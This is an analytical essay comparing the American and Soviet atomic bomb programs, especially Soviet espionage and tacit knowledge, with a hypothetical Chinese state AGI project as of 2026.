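# Lessons from the Soviet and American bomb programs for an authoritarian state AGI project

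## The two bomb programs and the idea of a state AGI project

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan in August. The war had wrecked the Soviet Union, yet the country tested its own bomb in August 1949. A secret-police chief managed the Soviet program, which relied on a strong community of physicists, prison labour, and designs that spies had taken from the American program. It is a precedent to consider when asking whether an authoritarian government could build very advanced artificial intelligence, or catch up with a rival that had built it first.

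Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ: Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and most of these also required some degree of autonomy. A coercive state is one that can compel scientists and firms, restrict their movement and punish unwelcome speech, with no independent court or press to stop it. A state AGI project is an effort to build AGI that a government directs, funds and controls. Subsidizing or regulating private laboratories is not enough. Stalin's Soviet Union was a coercive state in this sense, and China is one now. However, China's leading AI developers are companies, and on the public evidence a Chinese state AGI project remains hypothetical.

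Comparing the bomb programs to a state AGI project requires some care. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recommends reading the bomb's history like another traveller's account of a nearby country, useful for its warnings but not as a map.

### How a fission bomb is made

When a neutron hits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction grows exponentially. When each split causes two more, the number of splits reaches 2^80 after eighty rounds, or about 10^24, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. All eighty rounds take about a millionth of a second. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost at once, and within a few months physicists in several countries had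 realized that a bomb might be possible.

The hardest bomb ingredient to get is the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but about one percent heavier, so enrichment plants have to separate the two by mass. One American plant bent beams of uranium atoms with magnets, and another pushed uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. According to Ord, the Americans tried several methods at once and realised only late in the war that they could use them in sequence, each at the stage where it worked best.

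The other route uses a nuclear reactor. A moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, slows the neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a controlled chain reaction. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two, though the radiation is so intense that the Americans ran their separation plant by remote control.

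With enriched uranium, the bomb is fairly simple. In the gun-type design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another, and together they exceed the critical mass, the amount needed for a runaway reaction. This design fails with plutonium, because plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, which sets off the reaction before the pieces have properly met, and the bomb fizzles. Plutonium needed the implosion design, in which shaped explosives all round a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards in an instant. Ord doubts that the Americans would have managed this in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The United States tested an implosion bomb in July 1945 and dropped another on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb largely copied the design.

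### The two programs side by side

The American and Soviet governments both took a serious step toward a bomb in September 1942, but the American step was much larger. A committee in Washington had spent only $15 million on the subject in three years. That September the army appointed General Leslie Groves to lead the project and gave it top priority, and the government spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years. The historian David Holloway describes the Soviet side in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). On 28 September 1942, Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible at all. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project still had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. Stalin made it the state's highest priority only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

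| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale work | from October 1939 | from September 1942, after the German invasion had halted earlier research |
| Full commitment | September 1942 | August 1945 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Manager | Leslie Groves | Lavrentiy Beria |
| Leading scientists | Robert Oppenheimer | Igor Kurchatov, Yulii Khariton |
| Workforce | about 125,000 at the peak, June 1944 | over 600,000 in 1951 |

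The Americans took just under three years from full commitment to first test. The Soviets took four, even though they had the American design and knew a bomb would work. Kurchatov had promised bombs for 1947, so the program that seemed alarmingly fast in Washington was two years behind schedule.

The two programs had surprisingly similar chains of command. In the American program, Groves, an army engineer, had a large budget and the authority to use it. Under him, the theoretical physicist Oppenheimer ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Beria, who oversaw the police and intelligence services, ran the whole Soviet program. A special committee of nine supervised the work, and a directorate managed the plants. Khariton, Oppenheimer's counterpart, led the Soviet weapons laboratory from 1946. Kurchatov had no exact American equivalent, because he was scientific adviser for everything from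 uranium enrichment to reactors. Each Soviet nuclear plant also had a resident secret policeman, officially "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director. In late 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score, and by mid-1946 Kapitsa was out of the project.

The cost of the American program is unusually well documented. Ord puts the total up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 money, which was 0.75 percent of a year's national income or nine days of war spending. Some 60 percent went to Oak Ridge, where the enrichment plants were, and 20 percent to Hanford, where the reactors made plutonium. All the scientific work took 8 percent. Bad working conditions caused so much turnover that around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. Headcount is a better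 measure of the Soviet program, because a total in roubles would mean little when planners set the prices and labour camps supplied some of the workers.

Holloway breaks down the official figure for 1951. About 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and the remaining 100,000 or so worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium works and elsewhere. So half of the workforce was finding and mining ore, which the Americans could largely import from the Belgian Congo. Excluding miners and prospectors, the Soviet total was about 300,000, still more than twice the American peak, though by 1951 the Soviet Union was producing bombs and no longer just trying to make its first.

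Prisoners did much of the manual work on the Soviet bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, describes the supply of labour from the camps as unlimited. The scientists worked among informers and under threat of punishment, but most believed that their country needed the bomb. Some could decline to work on it, though explaining why in public would have been dangerous. Andrei Sakharov, later the best-known Soviet dissident, turned down the atomic project more than once before he was drawn into work on the hydrogen bomb.

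Ord distinguishes "grind", the progress that money and ordinary labour can buy, from "insight", the sudden progress that a few very able people make. Most of the spending in the American program went on grind, which a coercive state can order on a large scale. Insight took little of the money, but neither government could have produced many more first-rate physicists in the time it had.

### How a frontier model is made

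A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Making one starts with data, mostly an enormous amount of text, which software splits into short pieces called tokens. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the first and broadest stage of training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, computes an error (usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token), and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the function to reduce the error. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, so the model acquires knowledge from the data without anyone writing it in by hand.

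A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the finished model. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Moonshot posted the weights online for anyone to download, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes, whereas most leading American companies keep theirs secret.

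After the first stage of training, a model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training, which covers all later training, makes the model useful at tasks and shapes how it behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task such as fixing a bug, a scoring system rates the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation.

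Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work out of it. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that comes mainly from specialised chips. A developer with many users or many AI agents at work needs a great deal of compute long after training ends.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Private companies build and fund the American frontier models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead in October, partly because Washington restricts sales of the best AI chips to China. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year, more than ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole American bomb program.

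China's strongest developers are also companies: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Z.ai. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, the market valued Z.ai at $65 billion by July, on revenue of $105 million the year before. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October, with backing from the internet company Tencent. A firm inside a state-funded crash program would have little need to raise money from investors.

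Estimates of how far the Chinese models trail range from about four months to eight. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Mozilla put the gap at four months for models with public weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, estimates about half a year but admits that there is no solid way to measure it.

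The Chinese state most visibly directs how AI is used. Under its "AI Plus" policy, it wants AI in 90 percent of the economy by 2030. It has set up more than 30 national bases for trying out applications, and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that AI has already reached over 80 percent of key industries. That number comes from the state planning agency, so it is better evidence of what officials want to achieve than of how much work AI does. The state also steers the choice of chips. It limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, and MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes incentives for data centres to switch to domestic chips.

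China is tightening control over the models themselves. In October 2026, two ministries published draft export rules covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, such as Kimi K3 (Chan 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet.

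Within those limits, the firms choose their own research, raise their own capital and compete for customers. They also disagree about how to make AI more capable. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Z.ai concentrates on programs that write code, while ByteDance and Tencent put more into models that predict how the physical world responds to an action. The phrase "managed pluralism", from Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026), fits this arrangement. State-linked bodies account for nearly a quarter of the generative AI services registered with the Chinese internet regulator, according to Harvard D3, a research institute.

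Russia, the heir to the Soviet program, is not close to the frontier. Its best-known language models come from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

Many observers think that China's leaders mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading, and notes that the commissions and think tanks calling for an "AGI Manhattan project" are in the United States. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Communist Party's science and technology commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*). When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in July 2026, he placed AI in a line with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies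 changed the world by spreading through it, and later in the speech Xi asks how AI can reach everyone (Xi 2026, *Full text*).

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. Local governments began AGI pilot schemes in 2020, and in April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. On this view, wide use and frontier research support each other. Use brings in money and political credit, and research secures technology that foreigners can't cut off. The national five-year plan of March 2026 lends this view some support, since it calls on the country to "explore pathways" toward AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, and could safely be translated that way in 2017. But Qian points out that the new plan lists general-purpose models separately, so the term probably means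 AGI here.

Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near or decisive. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and the enthusiasm has mostly come from scientists, who present their research in the language of AI Plus because the state rewards it. This seems the best reading of the documents, but the documents may be poor evidence. For example, Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute described this in terms of the government's adoption targets, although American labs would call it a step towards AI that improves itself.

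Both camps are arguing about what Beijing intends, and neither points to a program with one director, one budget and a deadline, such as Groves had from 1942 and Beria from 1945. A secret program is harder to rule out. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because prominent scientists had begun to disappear from the journals. Chinese laboratories have not stopped publishing in the same way. They still put out detailed technical reports, and Moonshot released the weights of its best model. That could change without much warning. By July 2026, according to AsiaOne, officials had already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including ones not yet released.

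## What atomic espionage gave the Soviet Union

Soviet spies stole about 10,000 typed pages of material, by one Soviet estimate. It included reactor drawings, methods of enriching uranium, tables of measurements and a description of the implosion bomb. A source in Canada also handed over 162 micrograms of a uranium isotope. A common estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. To test that estimate, this section follows the material in the order it arrived, because much of it was useless until a physicist read it and some of it soon became public.

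### A report that Moscow did not use

Soviet physicists already had the central idea. Shortly before the German invasion of June 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Khariton calculated that the critical mass for a bomb was about 10 kilograms, building on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Peierls also drew on this paper for a secret 1940 memorandum, in which he and Otto Frisch argued that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. The British government set up a committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD, to check the claim. In July 1941 the committee reported that 25 pounds would be enough and that the work would take two or three years, and Churchill decided to go ahead.

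The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941. Holloway says John Cairncross passed it on, while Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, credits Donald Maclean with the first news of the British plans. Both men belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of Englishmen who had become Soviet agents in the 1930s.

Moscow did nothing with the report. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that was years away would not help. Beria, who controlled the intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material from the Cambridge spies seemed too good. According to a KGB officer's letter in Carnegie Quarterly, he thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work "which had no future". The Chinese historian Zhang (2023) gives another motive in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, which draws on the hundreds of documents published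 since the Soviet archives opened. An intelligence official had proposed a commission of leading physicists to assess the reports, but Beria blocked it for fear of a quarrel with Britain. He could easily have had both worries.

The suspicion of a trap was reasonable. An enemy might well send false reports to make the Soviet Union waste a fortune, and only a physicist could tell them from real ones. But the intelligence services, which could not judge the reports, kept almost all of them to themselves. In May 1942 military intelligence began asking the Academy of Sciences whether a uranium weapon was realistic. The Academy, which had not seen the reports, replied that it had no information on foreign research and thought that military use during the war was unlikely. Beria's report to Stalin on the subject, written in March 1942, was not sent until October.

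Other sources helped break the deadlock. Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science in the wartime government, obtained a captured German notebook with calculations for an atomic bomb. A young physicist, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission. Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted the directive that Stalin signed that September, and outside experts then gained access to the files through Beria's report. On 27 November 1942 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave Kurchatov the intelligence to assess. Kurchatov wrote the same day that the Soviet Union was behind in every part of uranium research and should put its best people on the problem.

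More than a year had passed since the MAUD report arrived. The delay probably did little harm to the Soviet program, since the country could hardly have built enrichment plants in the winter of 1941. A similar delay would matter more to a state AGI project with resources to spare. Stolen research is of little use while it stays with a security service that can't tell whether it is genuine.

### What arrived from 1943 to 1945

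After November 1942, the intelligence services collected material and Kurchatov assessed it, listing in his assessments what he wanted to know next. This was efficient, and the early reports changed the program's direction several times.

The most important early intelligence was about plutonium. Soviet physicists had thought uranium-238 useless. Reports from late 1942 and the first half of 1943 indicated that it could be turned into plutonium, a bomb material that could be made without separating isotopes. Kurchatov made this argument in a March 1943 memorandum, asked the spies for more information, and checked their figures with his own calculations. By July, plutonium was one of the program's priorities.

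The reports also changed the choice of reactor. Before the war Soviet physicists had favoured a reactor using enriched uranium and ordinary water, although they could not enrich uranium. In July 1943 Kurchatov went back to natural uranium with graphite or heavy water, as the Americans and British had. A year later military intelligence delivered precise drawings, test records and manufacturers' instructions for the first American reactor, along with a secret handbook of the physical constants.

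Kurchatov learned which enrichment methods the British and Americans had tried and which looked best. According to Zhang, details about pushing uranium gas through porous barriers allowed Soviet researchers to skip the early experiments. They had less intelligence on magnetic separation, began it later, and succeeded with it a year later than with the barriers. This suggests the intelligence helped, although the later start alone could explain the delay.

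The best source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He offered his help to the Soviet embassy in London in 1941 and refused payment. By the end of 1944 he was working at Los Alamos. Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read letters there, but Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies. Fuchs kept passing secrets after he returned to Britain in 1946, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 1950. According to TIME's *SPIES*, a committee of the US Congress concluded that no other spy "in the history of nations" had done more damage.

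Fuchs warned the Soviets that plutonium made in a reactor contains too much plutonium-240 for a gun-type bomb, because plutonium-240 often fissions spontaneously, without being hit by a neutron. Soviet physicists knew that spontaneous fission was possible, since Flerov and a colleague had discovered it in uranium in 1940. But they had no plutonium to measure, and their first reactor did not start until December 1946. Without the warning, they might have spent years trying to build a gun-type plutonium bomb.

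Fuchs also supplied the alternative, a detailed description of the implosion bomb, which reached Soviet scientists in the second half of 1945. Another Los Alamos physicist, Ted Hall, had independently passed on information about implosion, which made it less likely that Fuchs's design was disinformation. Material kept arriving after the war, including a 1948 report that gave the dimensions of several types of American bomb. Kurchatov valued the report, though he believed his own design was more efficient.

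### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Even with all this information, the Soviet leaders treated the bomb as a research project until August 1945. Their agents had told them the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July, which was wrong by only six days. Yet in May 1945, according to Holloway, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for just 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Until a bomb exploded, the agents' figures for its power came only from calculations.

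Hiroshima showed everyone at once, including people without spies, that an atomic bomb could be built. The British were secretly recording a group of captured German physicists in a country house. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, dismissed the six o'clock news of the bomb, but by the nine o'clock news the group accepted it and began to discuss how much fissile material a bomb would need. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that American officials now wondered how soon another country would have one.

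Stalin began a crash program within two weeks of Hiroshima. The bombing also made the stolen papers more valuable, because the design in them had now worked. Learning from spies that a bomb was possible helped the Soviet Union little, because its leaders did not fully believe it while it was secret, and the bombing made it public on 6 August.

With the hydrogen bomb, too, a public announcement had more effect than secret reports. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept for the bomb, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study the possibility. In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists advised going ahead, but Beria took no action. At the end of January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria asked for draft decrees at once, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Beria had been busy with the first atomic test in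 1949, which explains some of the delay.

A rival's AGI could provide the same kind of proof. If the developer sold access to it or used it openly, every government would soon know that AGI was possible, even if the developer kept its methods secret. If the developer used it only inside its own laboratory, other governments would have no such proof, and spies could then also contribute the knowledge that AGI was possible.

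The American government also published a good deal of technical information. Groves had authorized the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account of the project, partly to settle what its scientists could reveal. The Smyth Report came out within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. It described the reactors, the production of plutonium and the enrichment methods the Americans had used on a large scale, but it left out implosion. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish 1996), an account of a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans, says that tens of thousands of copies had appeared in Russian by the end of 1945 and that project scientists used the report as a textbook.

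Kurchatov already knew much of this, but it was new to the people under him. Hardly any of them could see the stolen papers, while the published Smyth Report could go to every engineer. Liya Sokhina, a chemist at the Soviet plutonium works, said at the reunion that both the secret material and the Smyth Report had helped, but that Soviet scientists still had to do the dangerous work of producing plutonium. The report also limits how much credit the spies deserve. Without any spies, the Soviet program would still have learned in August 1945 that the Americans had made plutonium in graphite reactors, though not how to make the plutonium explode.

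### What it cost to use stolen work

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Some scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems and had produced the results. Khariton and a few others knew the truth. Secrecy was so strict that in August 1953, just before the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, one design manager leaned on the bomb and complained that some other centre must have built the hydrogen weapon that the prime minister had just announced.

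Secrecy made the theft less efficient, because nobody could cite the stolen results and the scientists had to derive them again. But they would have had to repeat much of the work anyway. Kurchatov feared at first that the documents were fabricated to mislead Soviet science, and the weapons laboratory did many experiments and calculations before it accepted the American design as genuine. Repeating the work also gave the staff practical skill that they could not get from the documents.

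Khariton's laboratory also slowed work on its own, better design to concentrate on copying the American bomb. The Soviet design, tested in September 1951, had about twice the power of the copy. Shamberg puts its weight at little more than half that of the copy, and Reed and Kramish put it at two-thirds. The first three production copies of the American bomb, which inspectors accepted that year, were already obsolete.

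Khariton defended the decision decades later. Given the tense relations with the United States, he thought that using an untested design for the first explosion would have been irresponsible. Stalin and Beria, who did not fully trust their own scientists, also wanted the American design. The choice made sense for a government that cared most about avoiding a failed test. Besides saving time, the American design gave that government certainty, which estimates of years saved do not measure.

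Stolen ideas can also be wrong. Two Soviet groups studied the hydrogen bomb from 1948, but only Zeldovich's received Fuchs's information about the American concept, known as the classical Super. Sakharov, who was in the other group, thought of a different design, with layers of fissile material and fusion fuel, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953. Neither country ever made the classical Super work. In 1948 the Americans did not yet know that their idea was a dead end, so Fuchs could not have warned the Soviets. With the atomic bomb, by contrast, the Soviets were copying something the Americans had finished.

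### How much time did the spies save?

Espionage saved the Soviet bomb program about one to three years, according to informed estimates of how long the work would have taken without it. Shamberg reports that, according to several publications, the American design alone saved a year. The Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Carnegie Quarterly, summarizing Holloway, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without espionage, two to three years after the actual first test in 1949.

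Participants disagree about how much espionage contributed, and most of them had a stake in the answer. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed that spies deserved the main credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version*. Khariton did admit that the first bomb copied the American one, and his admission carries weight because he was officially credited with the design. At the 1996 reunion, the spy officer Vladimir Barkovsky agreed with the physicists that the Soviets had solved the scientific problems themselves. Other veterans there insisted that they had worked without foreign intelligence, but Reed and Kramish point out that they had no way of knowing. If Kurchatov had presented a stolen result as his own idea, they would have taken it for Soviet work.

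The archives are better evidence because they contain what Kurchatov wrote at the time. In 1943 he told the official supervising the project that the intelligence material made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the research. According to Zhang, Russian historians generally rate the spies' contribution highly, although some play it down. Zhang concludes that the Soviet Union could have done all the nuclear research alone, but would have needed far more time and resources. That seems right, though Zhang does not say how much more time.

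The Soviet bomb program finished almost two years late even though it had the stolen American design throughout. A decree of June 1946 required the weapons laboratory to build its first experimental bombs by September 1947. In February 1948 another decree cited unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties and moved the deadline for the plutonium bomb to March 1949. The test took place that August. The delay was about as long as the time that espionage is usually credited with saving.

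Making plutonium caused much of the delay. Holloway recalls that problems with the first production reactor shut it down for a year. The stoppage was probably shorter, because the reactor started in June 1948 and its fuel had yielded enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of June 1949. Even so, the works had produced only 8.7 grams of plutonium metal by the end of March 1949. The Soviets took 32 months to get from the first chain reaction to the first test, compared with 31 for the Americans. If stolen papers had removed the main obstacles, the Soviets should have been much faster. But the Soviet Union had just been devastated by war and was short of uranium, so without the papers it might well have been slower than the Americans.

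The Soviet Union's slow progress on enriched uranium is the strongest evidence that espionage did not save it much time. Spies had reported on enrichment methods since 1941, and Kurchatov chose the leading one in 1943. The Soviets separated small amounts in the laboratory, but Holloway says they had no highly enriched uranium for bombs until 1951, and Zhang gives December 1950 as the first month of factory production. Despite years of good information, they did not have a working plant in time for the first bomb.

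The bomb's design is the strongest evidence that espionage did save time. The weapons laboratory had solved its design problems by January 1949 and spent the next seven months on tests, so the bomb was ready only shortly after the plutonium. If the laboratory had needed another year for the design and then run the same tests, the explosion would have come about a year later, even though the plutonium was ready. Saving a year of design work may therefore have brought the explosion forward by almost a year.

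Fuchs's warning about spontaneous fission could have saved more time. Los Alamos gave up on its plutonium gun in the summer of 1944 and needed about a year, with some of the best physicists in the world, to make implosion work. Without the warning, a Soviet team could have measured the problem only after December 1946, when its first reactor began to make plutonium. It would then have had to think of implosion, or take up an idea it had neglected, and develop it from the start. That could have delayed a plutonium bomb until 1950 or 1951. By then enriched uranium was becoming available for a simpler gun-type bomb, which limits how long the first Soviet bomb could have been delayed, unless a program without spies had also been slower at enrichment.

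The earlier news about plutonium and reactors probably saved less time than its importance suggests. It let Kurchatov start about two years sooner than if he had waited for the Smyth Report. But his laboratory was tiny in those years, with only 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. The crash program of late 1945 would have repeated their work in far less than two years, though the early start did mean that the program began with a plan.

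Given these dates, espionage plausibly saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Most of that saving probably came from the Los Alamos intelligence, which provided a tested design and a warning about a dead end, and little of it from the reports on enrichment. An estimate of three years also assumes that Soviet enrichment would have gone much more slowly without the spies. That is possible, but the delays at the enrichment plants make it hard to argue that lack of information was the constraint.

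## Know-how that documents do not carry

Even with a stolen design, the Soviet program may have spent some of its time learning skills that the Americans had never written down and spies therefore could not copy. If training a frontier model depends on similar skills, a state AGI project would gain less from a rival's files than its leaders might hope.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, explain tacit knowledge with the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride cannot explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride from a list of instructions. The concept of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

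*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), presents the full argument. It defines explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it usually passes from person to person or has to be relearned from scratch.

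This definition covers knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, as well as knowledge that can't be. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran, where many of the first uranium centrifuges tore themselves apart. Engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a drop of sweat is enough to unbalance a machine that spins more than 60,000 times a minute. The missing knowledge could have been written down as an instruction to wear gloves. Other skills are harder to write down. Workers making one American warhead had to judge by eye when a metal surface had turned shiny and then slightly hazy, and no instrument did it as well.

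Polanyi had a political reason for his interest in the subject. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that Polanyi feared what Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia were doing to science. If the most important knowledge was personal, Polanyi reasoned, a state could never possess it and should leave scientists alone. The Soviet bomb counts against that conclusion. Beria did not need to possess the physicists' skills, because he could command the physicists. But his orders could not give them the skills developed at Los Alamos.

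### What the bomb makers had to learn

Los Alamos started with the central idea of the bomb, but leading physicists had badly underestimated the remaining work. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures on how a bomb would work. Eugene Wigner thought designing one would be easy once someone had made the plutonium, so he had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

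Many of the staff at Los Alamos worked on practical problems that the physicists had hardly considered. They had to learn to mold high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and in eighteen months they used more than 20,000 castings in test implosions, not counting the rejects. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as evidence that physics on paper was not enough. But they admit that the physicists may only have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, which can be learned by reading.

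"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, most of them American, on whether weapons design still depended on tacit skill. By the late 1980s designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but the programs left out some of the physics, and designers were pleased if a test came within 25 percent of the predicted yield. They relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the work, and by one estimate the United States had about fifty good designers. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

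These witnesses had a motive to stress their own judgment. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that their work needs constant practice is a good argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' software specialists. A more serious problem is that almost all the witnesses had worked on compact, highly refined warheads, in which a small error can ruin the explosion. A large, crude bomb tolerates more error, so their testimony is weaker evidence of what a beginner needs.

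### Copying the bomb in Britain

Britain and the Soviet Union both set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and Klaus Fuchs helped both. The Soviet designers had only his papers, while Britain had Fuchs himself, who remembered the work exceptionally well, and about twenty others who had been at Los Alamos. They compiled a manual that they hoped would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work".

The British team could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but this knowledge spared them little of the work. No one on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. The explosive lenses, the shaped blocks that focus the blast inwards, shrank unevenly in their molds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all British atomic research. By the start of 1952, the program had more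 than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on weapons.

The British bomb was not an exact copy either. The Americans had assembled theirs on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish assembly in flight. They then worried that a chain reaction might start during assembly, so they changed the core in 1950 and again in 1951. They made these changes for safety, and lost skills had little to do with them.

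Soviet engineers had similar trouble. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the weapons laboratory, an official asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the government brought in Nikolai Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, as Khariton's deputy.

Britain took five years to build a bomb, from 1947 to 1952, even though it had Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs. The Soviet Union had none and took four. Stalin gave his project whatever it asked for, while British ministries refused to release skilled staff and the country spent less on plutonium, so we can't tell from this comparison how much Fuchs's presence was worth. It does show that a government with enough people and money could make up for having no one from Los Alamos. It also shows that a few veterans could not replace a laboratory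 of 3,000, since each knew only a part of the work.

### Livermore's first tests

In nearly every country, the time taken to design a bomb is hard to separate from the time taken to make its fissile material. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is an exception because it could draw on the national stock of that material. It opened in California in September 1952, and staff with clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written. Few of them had designed a weapon before, and poor relations between the laboratories made it hard to work together.

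Livermore's first two bombs, tested in March and April 1953, both fizzled. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025) puts each yield at about 0.2 kilotons, roughly a seventieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. A nuclear weapon normally vaporizes the tower that holds it, but more than half the tower remained after the first test, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002). A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

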